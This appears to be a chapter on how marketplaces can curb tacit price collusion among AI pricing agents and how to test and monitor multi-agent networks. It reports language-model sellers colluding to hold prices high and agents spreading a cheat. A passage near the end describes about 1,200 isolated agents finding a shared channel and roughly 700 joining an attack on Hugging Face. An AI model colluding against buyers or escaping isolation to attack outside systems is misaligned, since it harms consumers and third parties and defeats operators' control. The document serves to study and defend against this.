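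## Market rules that make tacit collusion harder

A platform controls many of the conditions under which sellers' agents set prices, though it cannot make them compete. Its most direct tool is a steering rule, which determines the sellers that buyers see, or see first. A seller that buyers never see earns nothing, so a steering rule can make undercutting more profitable.

### Showing buyers only the cheapest sellers

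In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied two rules for steering buyers to sellers. Under the lowest-price rule, the platform shows buyers only a fixed number of the lowest-priced sellers. Sellers that are not colluding then cut their prices to cost so that buyers still see them. Buyers pay less but have fewer products to choose from.

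The table applies this rule to the earlier market with four sellers, where the cost is 1.

| Sellers shown | Price if they compete | Consumer surplus | Price if they fully collude | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.33 | 1.02 | 2.05 | 0.36 |
| Three | 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.00 | 0.35 |
| Two | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.92 | 0.33 |
| One | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.29 |

If the sellers compete, hiding one or two of them helps buyers. In general, buyers gain as long as they see more than about 37% of the sellers. If the sellers fully collude, hiding some of them always hurts buyers, because the price falls too little to make up for the lost choice.

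The rule can also make collusion harder to sustain. Suppose buyers see only one seller, and all four sellers charge the same high price. Each has an equal chance of appearing, so each earns a quarter of the joint profit on average. A seller that undercuts slightly takes the whole profit for one round, but earns nothing afterwards if its rivals retaliate by cutting their prices to cost. Colluding is more profitable than undercutting if the discount factor is above 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, compared with 0.56 when buyers see all four sellers. The rule can therefore stop moderately patient sellers from colluding, but not very patient ones.

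### Letting a seller that cuts its price keep its place

The lasting-advantage rule also shows buyers only the cheapest seller, but that seller keeps its place in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

An example with two sellers shows why this works even if they are very patient. Suppose the margin is 0.30 and no seller can charge less than its cost of 1. If the sellers collude at 1.80, the most profitable price when buyers see one product, each earns 0.276 a round on average. A seller that undercuts slightly wins the place and can then lower its price to 1.30. Its rival would have to charge less than 1 to displace it, so the seller that undercut can earn 0.283 in every later round, more than it would by colluding.

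Patient sellers can no longer sustain the high price, because the reward for undercutting also lasts. Either seller could undercut, and they cannot both earn more than half of the joint profit, so no split satisfies both. A similar argument rules out collusion at any other price above cost. But the example assumes that rivals never sell at a loss to punish an undercutter. If they could cut their prices to zero, the margin would have to be about 1.29.

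In a 2020 working paper, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest tested both rules on pairs of Q-learning programs with a discount factor of 0.95. The table shows prices and the change in consumer surplus, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Rule | Price, products less alike | Consumer surplus | Price, products more alike | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | – | 1.74 | – |
| Lowest price | about 1.56 | −7% | about 1.60 | +35% |
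| Lasting advantage | about 1.38 | +25% | about 1.48 | +75% |

The figures for the lasting-advantage rule are its best results. They came when the platform applied the rule to 96% or 99% of buyers and showed both sellers to the rest. When the platform applied it to everyone, prices jumped back up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the programs then had trouble learning because a seller's profit often stayed the same over a wide range of prices. Too large a margin caused a similar problem. When the programs could keep track of which seller had the advantage, the best gain in consumer surplus doubled from 25% to 50%.

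The lasting-advantage rule was also less sensitive to how the programs learned. When products were less alike and the rules applied to 70% of buyers, it raised consumer surplus in 68% of 10,000 combinations of learning settings, compared with 13% for the lowest-price rule. With three sellers, the lasting-advantage rule raised it in 98% of combinations and the lowest-price rule in 0%.

Showing a single seller limits choice, but the theory gives little support for showing more. The *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023) proves that a version with several places can also bring prices down to cost, but only if there are many more sellers than places. With the demand used here, the proof for two places requires nearly 6,000 sellers. Another version gives newcomers a better chance by opening the place to everyone at random times. It still works in theory if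 these openings are rare enough and the margin is large enough.

Sellers could get around either rule by listing a low price and adding charges later, or by lowering quality. A platform should therefore compare the full cost of equivalent products.

### Learning a rule while the sellers learn theirs

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) had the platform learn its own steering rule. The platform sets a price threshold and shows every seller at or below it, so buyers can still choose from the full range of products.

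In each training episode, two Q-learning sellers adapt to the platform's rule for 50,000 rounds. In each of the next 30 rounds, the platform's program receives a reward equal to that round's consumer surplus. Because of this delay, the program learns from how sellers behave once they have adapted. When it received a reward in every round, the rules it learned were no better than the lasting-advantage rule.

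With the delay, both sellers ended up charging the lowest available price above cost, about 1.24, and buyers saw both. Consumer surplus was close to its maximum and well above its level under either rule that Johnson and colleagues designed. The lowest-price rule also helped buyers in this market, although it had hurt them in the 2020 simulations with the same demand. The results may differ because sellers here had only five prices to choose from instead of 15.

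A low fixed threshold fails if costs rise. When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67, consumer surplus fell to zero because no seller could meet the threshold without making a loss. A threshold that varied with current prices worked much better, provided that sellers charged random prices in 40% of the reward rounds during training.

The platform could learn good rules without access to the sellers' private information. But training took 50 million rounds, or about 1,000 episodes, and the sellers restarted their learning in each episode. A real marketplace could not put its sellers through so many rule changes, so it would have to train on simulated sellers that resemble them.

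All of these tests used Q-learning programs. Language-model sellers may respond differently, although losing all their buyers would give them an immediate reason to reconsider a high price.

### Changing whom sellers meet and what they see

Replacing a seller's rivals weakens the threat of retaliation only if the new rivals do not retaliate too. Michihiro Kandori (1992) and Glenn Ellison (1994) showed that cooperation can survive random rematching even among players who cannot recognise one another. It survives because anyone who meets a defector starts defecting, and the defection spreads until it reaches the player who started it.

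Suppose 1,000 sellers are randomly re-paired every round, and any seller whose rival charges a low price starts doing the same. If one seller undercuts, the number charging low prices nearly doubles each round at first and reaches half the pool after about ten rounds. If sellers change prices every minute, that takes only about ten minutes, so a patient seller still has reason not to undercut. Reshuffling discourages collusion more when the pool is large and prices change infrequently. These results concern ideally rational players, but language-model agents may not punish strangers in this way.

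Hiding rivals' prices has more direct experimental support. It weakened collusion in the two-seller markets that Keppo and colleagues tested. In one typical run, the seller that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The rival tried 1.65, saw no response and switched to undercutting at 1.55. In an open shop, however, a seller's agent could pose as a buyer to collect prices. Hiding prices is more practical when sellers send private quotes, as the factory's suppliers do.

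A platform can also add a competitor. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment by Fish and colleagues with pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. When the prompt emphasized profit, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. A third seller that priced at random lowered prices more than either a warning or a financial penalty did, and brought them below the competitive level for a market with such a seller.

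Other new sellers may not have the same effect. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, adding a third seller of the same kind raised prices. A platform that ran its own seller to keep prices down would also be competing with the sellers it serves, and might be tempted to steer buyers towards itself.

### Choosing an auction format

Instead of the first-price auction described earlier, the factory could buy parts through a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins and is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. A supplier that cares only about the current auction then does best to bid its true cost, whatever the other suppliers bid.

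Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) found that Q-learning bidders learned to collude in first-price auctions but not in second-price ones. The highest bid won in these auctions, so the colluding bidders kept their bids low. Telling bidders what bid they would have needed to win made first-price auctions more competitive, so hiding information is not always the best way to prevent collusion.

Agents that collude deliberately could do better in a second-price auction than in a first-price one. Suppose one supplier's cost is 6, the other's is 7, and the factory will pay at most 10. If the first bids 6 and the second bids 10, the first wins and receives 10. The second has no reason to break this arrangement, because it could win only by bidding below 6, and would then receive 6 for a part that costs it 7. In a first-price auction, the first supplier would have to bid close to 10 to get the same price,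 and the second could win by bidding 9.

The better auction format therefore depends on the agents. A second-price auction may suit simple learning programs, while a first-price auction gives members of a deliberate cartel more reason to break their agreement.

### Prohibitions and penalties

A platform can instruct agents not to collude, or it can make collusion cost them money. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in a market where two sellers chose how much of each of two products to make. Each seller could make one of the products more cheaply than its rival. The sellers could collude by dividing the market so that each supplied almost all of one product.

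The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others. Each condition had 90 runs. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, with 4 counted as severe, based on how far each seller specialised and how concentrated each product's supply was, relative to the one-round equilibrium.

| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
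| No rules | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

In the last condition, ordinary software watched for signs of market division, such as specialisation and simultaneous changes in output. It first warned the seller, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the seller. Sellers that diversified again could earn relief.

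Such a penalty deters a seller that cares only about profit if

chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from collusion

If collusion adds $100 a round and the platform penalizes it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400 to offset the gain. The threat of a penalty was rarely enough to prevent collusion. The software acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines in total.

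The fall in severe collusion may overstate the benefit to buyers. The software penalised specialisation and concentration, the same things that determined the collusion score, and its notices told sellers to diversify. The sellers responded, but they could have made both products and still kept prices high. Their profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that.

In other experiments, instructions had some effect. GPT-5 Mini sellers responded when Keppo and colleagues explicitly told them to avoid collusion. In Garra's experiment, a warning reduced pricing above the competitive level but did not eliminate it. The choice of model cannot explain the whole difference, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested GPT-5 Mini, and its average collusion score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the written prohibition.

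The task may be a better explanation. A seller that sets prices can obey the prohibition by charging less. In the market with two products, sellers under the prohibition were instructed not to specialize but also to maximize their own profit. These instructions conflict because once a rival is making large amounts of one product, a seller usually earns more by concentrating on the other. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a prohibition could lower prices without changing which seller makes which product.

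In an open marketplace, sellers write their agents' instructions, so a platform can rely more on penalties than on prohibitions. The penalty should depend on the harm. Garra cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which damages that rise with the overcharge lower the price an established cartel charges. Fixed fines do not change that price in the model, because a cartel that is caught pays the same fine however much it overcharges.

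Garra tested this idea by deducting expected damages from sellers' profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. A real platform would have to estimate that level without knowing sellers' costs. It might also fine honest sellers when rising costs make them all raise prices. A suspended seller could try to return under a new name.

### Pricing tools that discourage competition

Many sellers use repricing tools, which adjust their prices by simple rules. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how the design of these tools affects prices. Pairs of people used a dashboard to build pricing programs, which then competed for 50 rounds. Sellers had no costs and set whole-number prices from 2 to 10. Only the cheaper seller made a sale, with ties broken at random, so the market already had a lowest-price rule.

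Sellers can defeat that rule by matching each other's prices. If both start at 10 and match each other, each earns 5 a round on average. A seller that cuts its price to 9 earns 9 until its rival matches the cut on its next turn, then averages 4.5 a round. It gains 4 once and loses 0.5 in every later round, so the cut lowers its total earnings if more than eight rounds remain after the rival responds.

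Hillenbrand and colleagues tested three features found in commercial tools: warnings about price wars, advice from a language model and ready-made strategies. Most of the variations raised prices, mainly because sellers set higher starting prices and chose more cooperative rules. The average price was highest when the dashboard offered tit-for-tat, a ready-made strategy that copies the rival's behaviour. Adding advice from a language model did not raise prices further.

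When language models built the pricing programs, reasoning models reached substantially higher prices than people and often chose tit-for-tat. Models without reasoning charged low prices. A platform that wants competition should therefore be wary of making price-matching a default or of warning sellers about price wars. It should also retest its tools when it changes the model behind them.

### Whether the platform wants low prices

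Hillenbrand and colleagues point out that a platform paid by commission has an incentive to keep prices high. In the market with four sellers, total revenue per buyer is 1.31 at the competitive price of 1.33 and 1.57 at the monopoly price of 2.05. A platform that takes a percentage of sales therefore earns about 20% more when the sellers fully collude. It would earn the most at a price of about 1.88, so it has a reason to oppose the most extreme collusion but not to bring prices down to the competitive level.

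A fixed fee per sale changes this incentive. More buyers make a purchase when prices are low, so the platform earns more.

Lower prices can also attract more buyers to the platform. In the 2020 simulations, Johnson and colleagues calculated how many more buyers a platform using the lasting-advantage rule would need to keep its revenue from falling. For every 1% rise in consumer surplus, the number of buyers had to grow by 2% when products were less alike and about 0.3% when they were more alike. A platform with strong competitors is more likely to see such growth than one whose buyers have no alternative.

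### What competition law covers

Competition law mainly targets agreements. Brero and colleagues note that when programs learn to collude from their own profits, the collusion is unlikely to break antitrust law, because the sellers never explicitly agree to it. The law is stricter when competitors share a pricing tool or private data.

In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, for basing those recommendations on competing landlords' private data. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and would let it train its software on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with hidden prices as support for the theory behind the case.

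California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods used by two or more parties that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It applies whether the competitors' data is public or private.

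The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow companies to respond independently to rivals' public prices. But exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing tool can count as illegal collusion, and companies remain responsible for prices their algorithms set.

A platform that offers a pricing tool should therefore keep each seller's private data out of its recommendations to rivals, and leave sellers free to reject those recommendations. These rules do not clearly cover sellers that use separate agents and keep prices high just by watching each other, so their buyers depend largely on the platform's own rules.

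## Running a trial and watching the system in use

Most of the evidence for these market rules and the other design choices comes from simulations and small experiments. A designer therefore has to test a topology with the platform's own agents before launch, compare it with what the platform would otherwise use, and keep measuring once people depend on it.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | Bad reading |
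|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | Share of opportunities to help another agent that agents take | No higher than with the alternative, or just as high when helping benefits nobody |
| Gains and losses of outsiders | Consumer surplus, damage to other teams' services and so on | Outsiders do worse as agents cooperate more |
| Collusion index | Sellers' profits in a test market with known costs and demand | Clearly above zero, or below zero because prices exceed the monopoly level |
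| Spread of a planted error | Average number of agents that each misled agent newly misleads | Above 1 in the early rounds |
| Committed share | Smallest share of never-changing agents that overturns a norm in half of the runs | For a useful norm, a share that one attacker could supply |

The designer should read the first two measures together. If sellers cooperate more and consumer surplus falls, the topology has helped them collude.

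A platform has to measure the collusion index in a test market because it rarely knows its sellers' real costs. In the earlier market with four sellers, a profit of 0.14 each would give an index of (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.5. After launch, the platform can repeat this test with the models its sellers use and track what real buyers pay for comparable goods.

The planted error should be harmless and easy to trace, such as a wrong opening date for an invented museum. It should also be something no agent would come up with independently, the way some agents in Vaid's networks came up with the cheat. The designer should plant the error at a hub in some runs and at an ordinary agent in others, and delete it from every agent's memory afterwards.

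Passaro and colleagues found the threshold share of committed agents to within one percentage point by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible shares. Some runs should have no committed agents, because in 15 of the conditions they tested, the agreement collapsed without them. A high threshold is good for a norm against cheating but bad for a norm of high prices, because a few sellers that always charge less could not end the high prices.

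### Why whole networks have to be randomised

If a designer applies a new rule to half the agents in a network, those agents still deal with the other half, and each half affects the other's results. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes this problem at LinkedIn. Suppose LinkedIn wants to know whether a new way of ranking posts makes writers more active, and shows the new ranking to a random half of readers. About half of each writer's readers would then see the new ranking, so there would be no separate groups of treated and untreated writers to compare. The measured effect would be about zero even if the real effect were large.

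Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, tested higher platform fees on Airbnb, a marketplace for short-term rentals. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they chose individual listings at random to pay the higher fee, and in the rest they gave every listing in a cluster the same fee. In the individual comparison, the higher fee appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing, but at least 19.76% of this figure came from interference, probably because some guests moved from listings with the higher fee to similar ones without it, which widened the gap between the two groups.

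For a trial of topologies, the designer should therefore assign each whole network to one topology or the other. This greatly reduces how much each agent adds to the evidence, because agents that influence each other tend to behave alike. The within-network correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if agents in the same network are no more alike than agents in different ones, and 1 if all the agents in a network behave identically. Statisticians use it to calculate the design effect, the number by which they divide the number of agents to find how many independent agents would provide the same information:

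design effect = 1 + (agents per network − 1) × within-network correlation

Twelve networks of 256 agents, as in Vaid's experiment, contain 3,072 agents. If the correlation is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 255 × 0.05 = 13.75, so the 3,072 agents provide about as much information as 223 independent agents. The table shows what happens if the designer divides the same agents into more networks.

| Networks | Agents in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent agents |
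|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 256 | 13.75 | 223 |
| 24 | 128 | 7.35 | 418 |
| 48 | 64 | 4.15 | 740 |

Adding agents to the existing networks hardly helps. With the assumed correlation of 0.05, 12 networks can never be worth more than 240 independent agents, however large they are. Dividing the same agents into more, smaller networks provides more information, but these may behave differently from the real network because a hub has fewer neighbours and an error has fewer agents to spread to. The designer should also estimate the correlation in a pilot, because if it were 0.2, the 12 networks would be worth only about 59 independent agents.

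If six of the 12 networks use each topology and about half of all agents cooperate, the smallest difference in cooperation rates between topologies that the trial can reliably detect is roughly 20 percentage points. A designer who mistakenly treated all 3,072 agents as independent would expect to detect a difference as small as 5 points.

The simplest sound analysis calculates one average for each network and compares these averages between topologies. With three networks per topology, there are only 20 ways to divide the six networks between the two topologies. If topology had no effect, all three networks with one topology would still do better than all three with the other one time in ten. With four networks per topology, that chance falls to one in 35, so four is a sensible minimum.

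### Trials in a live marketplace

Before launch, a designer can run as many separate copies of a network as the budget allows. A live marketplace is a single network, so the designer has to divide it into clusters that have little contact with each other.

LinkedIn's method places each reader in the same trial group as the writers they read most. Su and Yan measure the loss rate, which is the share of writers' contact that is with readers in the other group. The loss rate would be about 50% if LinkedIn assigned readers individually, and it was 30% with an earlier version of the method. Excluding every writer with a loss rate above 20% removed 85% of writers but lowered the overall rate only to 28.7%, because their readers still read other writers in both groups. Removing the writers with the highest loss rates a few at a time, and reassigning their readers after each step, worked much better.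 It lowered the overall rate to 17.5% and kept 83% of writers. In LinkedIn's job market, first grouping employers that shared many applicants cut the rate from 15.3% to 6.7%.

Su and Yan also correct for the contact that still crosses between groups. If 20% of contact crosses in each direction, the groups differ by only 80% − 20% = 60% of the full change. The designer divides the measured effect by 0.6, so a rise of 6 points becomes 10. This assumes that each additional affected contact has the same effect and that influence stops after one step. Both assumptions may fail for agents, since a single accepted cheat was enough for most of Vaid's agents and errors can pass through many agents. Keeping the loss rate low is therefore safer than relying on the correction.

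A trial like this can also miss the agents that matter most. LinkedIn's method starts by excluding the 0.1% of writers with the largest audiences, because their readers are in both groups. In a trial of topologies, the excluded agents would be the hubs, so the designer has to test them separately in copies of the network.

Another option is a switchback experiment, which randomly chooses the old or new rules for the whole marketplace each period. It doesn't require clusters, but the effects of one period can carry over into the next. Holtz and colleagues note that this is a problem for Airbnb because guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before booking.

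Agents with memory create the same problem. Pairs of sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment took 195 rounds on average to settle on a price, so a period of 50 rounds would mostly measure the transition. A platform that runs all the agents could clear their memories between periods, but this would also erase the relationships that cooperation may depend on. Switchbacks therefore suit rules that work immediately, such as the order in which buyers see offers. For rules that affect trust or prices over time, clusters are a better choice, though they need more agents for the same precision.

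### Connections that nobody planned

Even a careful trial tests only the network the designer set up, and agents may not stay within it. In the July 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from each other found a shared channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

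When agents are free to choose their contacts, a few can quickly become hubs. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied the first 12 days of Moltbook, a social platform for agents. Only about 1% of commenting relationships went both ways. Attention was also extremely unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one member has almost everything, was 0.992 for the upvotes accounts received, compared with 0.601 for the posts they wrote.

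Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, removed accounts from an LLM-based social network in different ways and measured how much of the largest connected group remained. They found that a densely connected core of 343 accounts, 0.9% of the total, largely held the network together.

| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Those that commented on the most others |
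|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 75% |
| 10% | 86% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 15% |

Removing the 20% of accounts that received comments from the most others did less damage, leaving 49% of the group. A platform that looks for hubs should therefore count how many others each agent contacts, as well as how many contact it.

This structure persisted as the platform aged. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that a few accounts dominated in all eight weeks observed. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of Moltbook with a similar period in the early history of Reddit, a discussion site for people. Moltbook had more one-way broadcasting and fewer exchanges in which accounts answered each other.

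It is unclear how much of this the agents did on their own. Lu and colleagues flagged 66.1% of accounts for at least one sign of coordinated control, and 35.2% of the accounts with profiles were linked to human operators. Connections remained very unequal after they removed the flagged accounts, so those accounts do not fully explain the hubs. Commenting takes an agent almost no effort, so networks of agents that trade or share work may develop differently.

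### Comparing the network in use with the plan

A platform can find unplanned connections by recording which agents exchange messages, trade or read each other's records. It should also record indirect contact, because two agents that never exchange messages are still connected if they share a file or memory. The names of groups are a poor guide to what happens in them. On Moltbook, Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the content of communities drifted away from their names over time.

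A single unplanned hub can let errors spread through a network designed to contain them. Suppose a designer gives each of 100 agents four neighbours, and a misled agent passes an error along each connection 0.2 times on average. The formula from Niu and colleagues then gives a reproduction number of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so errors tend to die out. Now suppose all 100 agents also start exchanging information with an unplanned helper agent. The average number of neighbours rises only from 4 to about 5.9, but the network's largest eigenvalue rises from 4 to 12.2, and the reproduction number rises to 2.4. An operator who tracked only the average number of neighbours would probably miss the danger.

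The platform should recalculate the reproduction number and the critical benefit-to-cost ratio from the recorded contacts, and track what share of contact falls outside the plan and what share goes through the busiest 1% of agents. How often it needs a new map depends on how quickly contacts change. At LinkedIn, about 85% of connections were still in use after 14 days, yet in the job market the loss rate rose from 6.7% to 8.5% over that time. Agents can change partners much faster than people, so a map could be out of date within hours.

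Replacing a model is a reason to repeat all the tests, even if the connections stay the same. When Lu and colleagues ran 22 models under identical conditions, the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all. Before the new model replaces the old one, it should go through the tests on the network as the agents actually use it. In an open marketplace, other companies can change their agents' models without telling anyone. The platform could require them to report changes, and could test on a regular schedule in case they don't.

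### Deciding in advance when to cut connections

The operator should decide before launch which readings will lead it to cut connections, which connections it will cut and who can order the cuts, because it will be tempted to explain away bad readings once the system earns money. For example, the operator might limit how many agents can read a hub's messages if a planted error's reproduction number exceeds 1, or separate a group of sellers if their collusion index passes a set level.

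Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Acting only after two bad readings in a row lowers this to about 11%, but two weeks is a long wait when agents act so quickly. The operator could instead repeat a doubtful test immediately, and cut connections at the first sign of something serious, such as agents attacking an outside system.

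The results from Moltbook suggest that cutting off the most active agents would break up a network much faster than cutting off agents at random. It would also interrupt the most useful work, so the operator should first test the cut on a copy of the network to check that essential tasks can continue. Agents may keep a false belief or a method of cheating they copied after losing contact with its source, so the operator should also clear shared records and restart the affected agents before reconnecting them.
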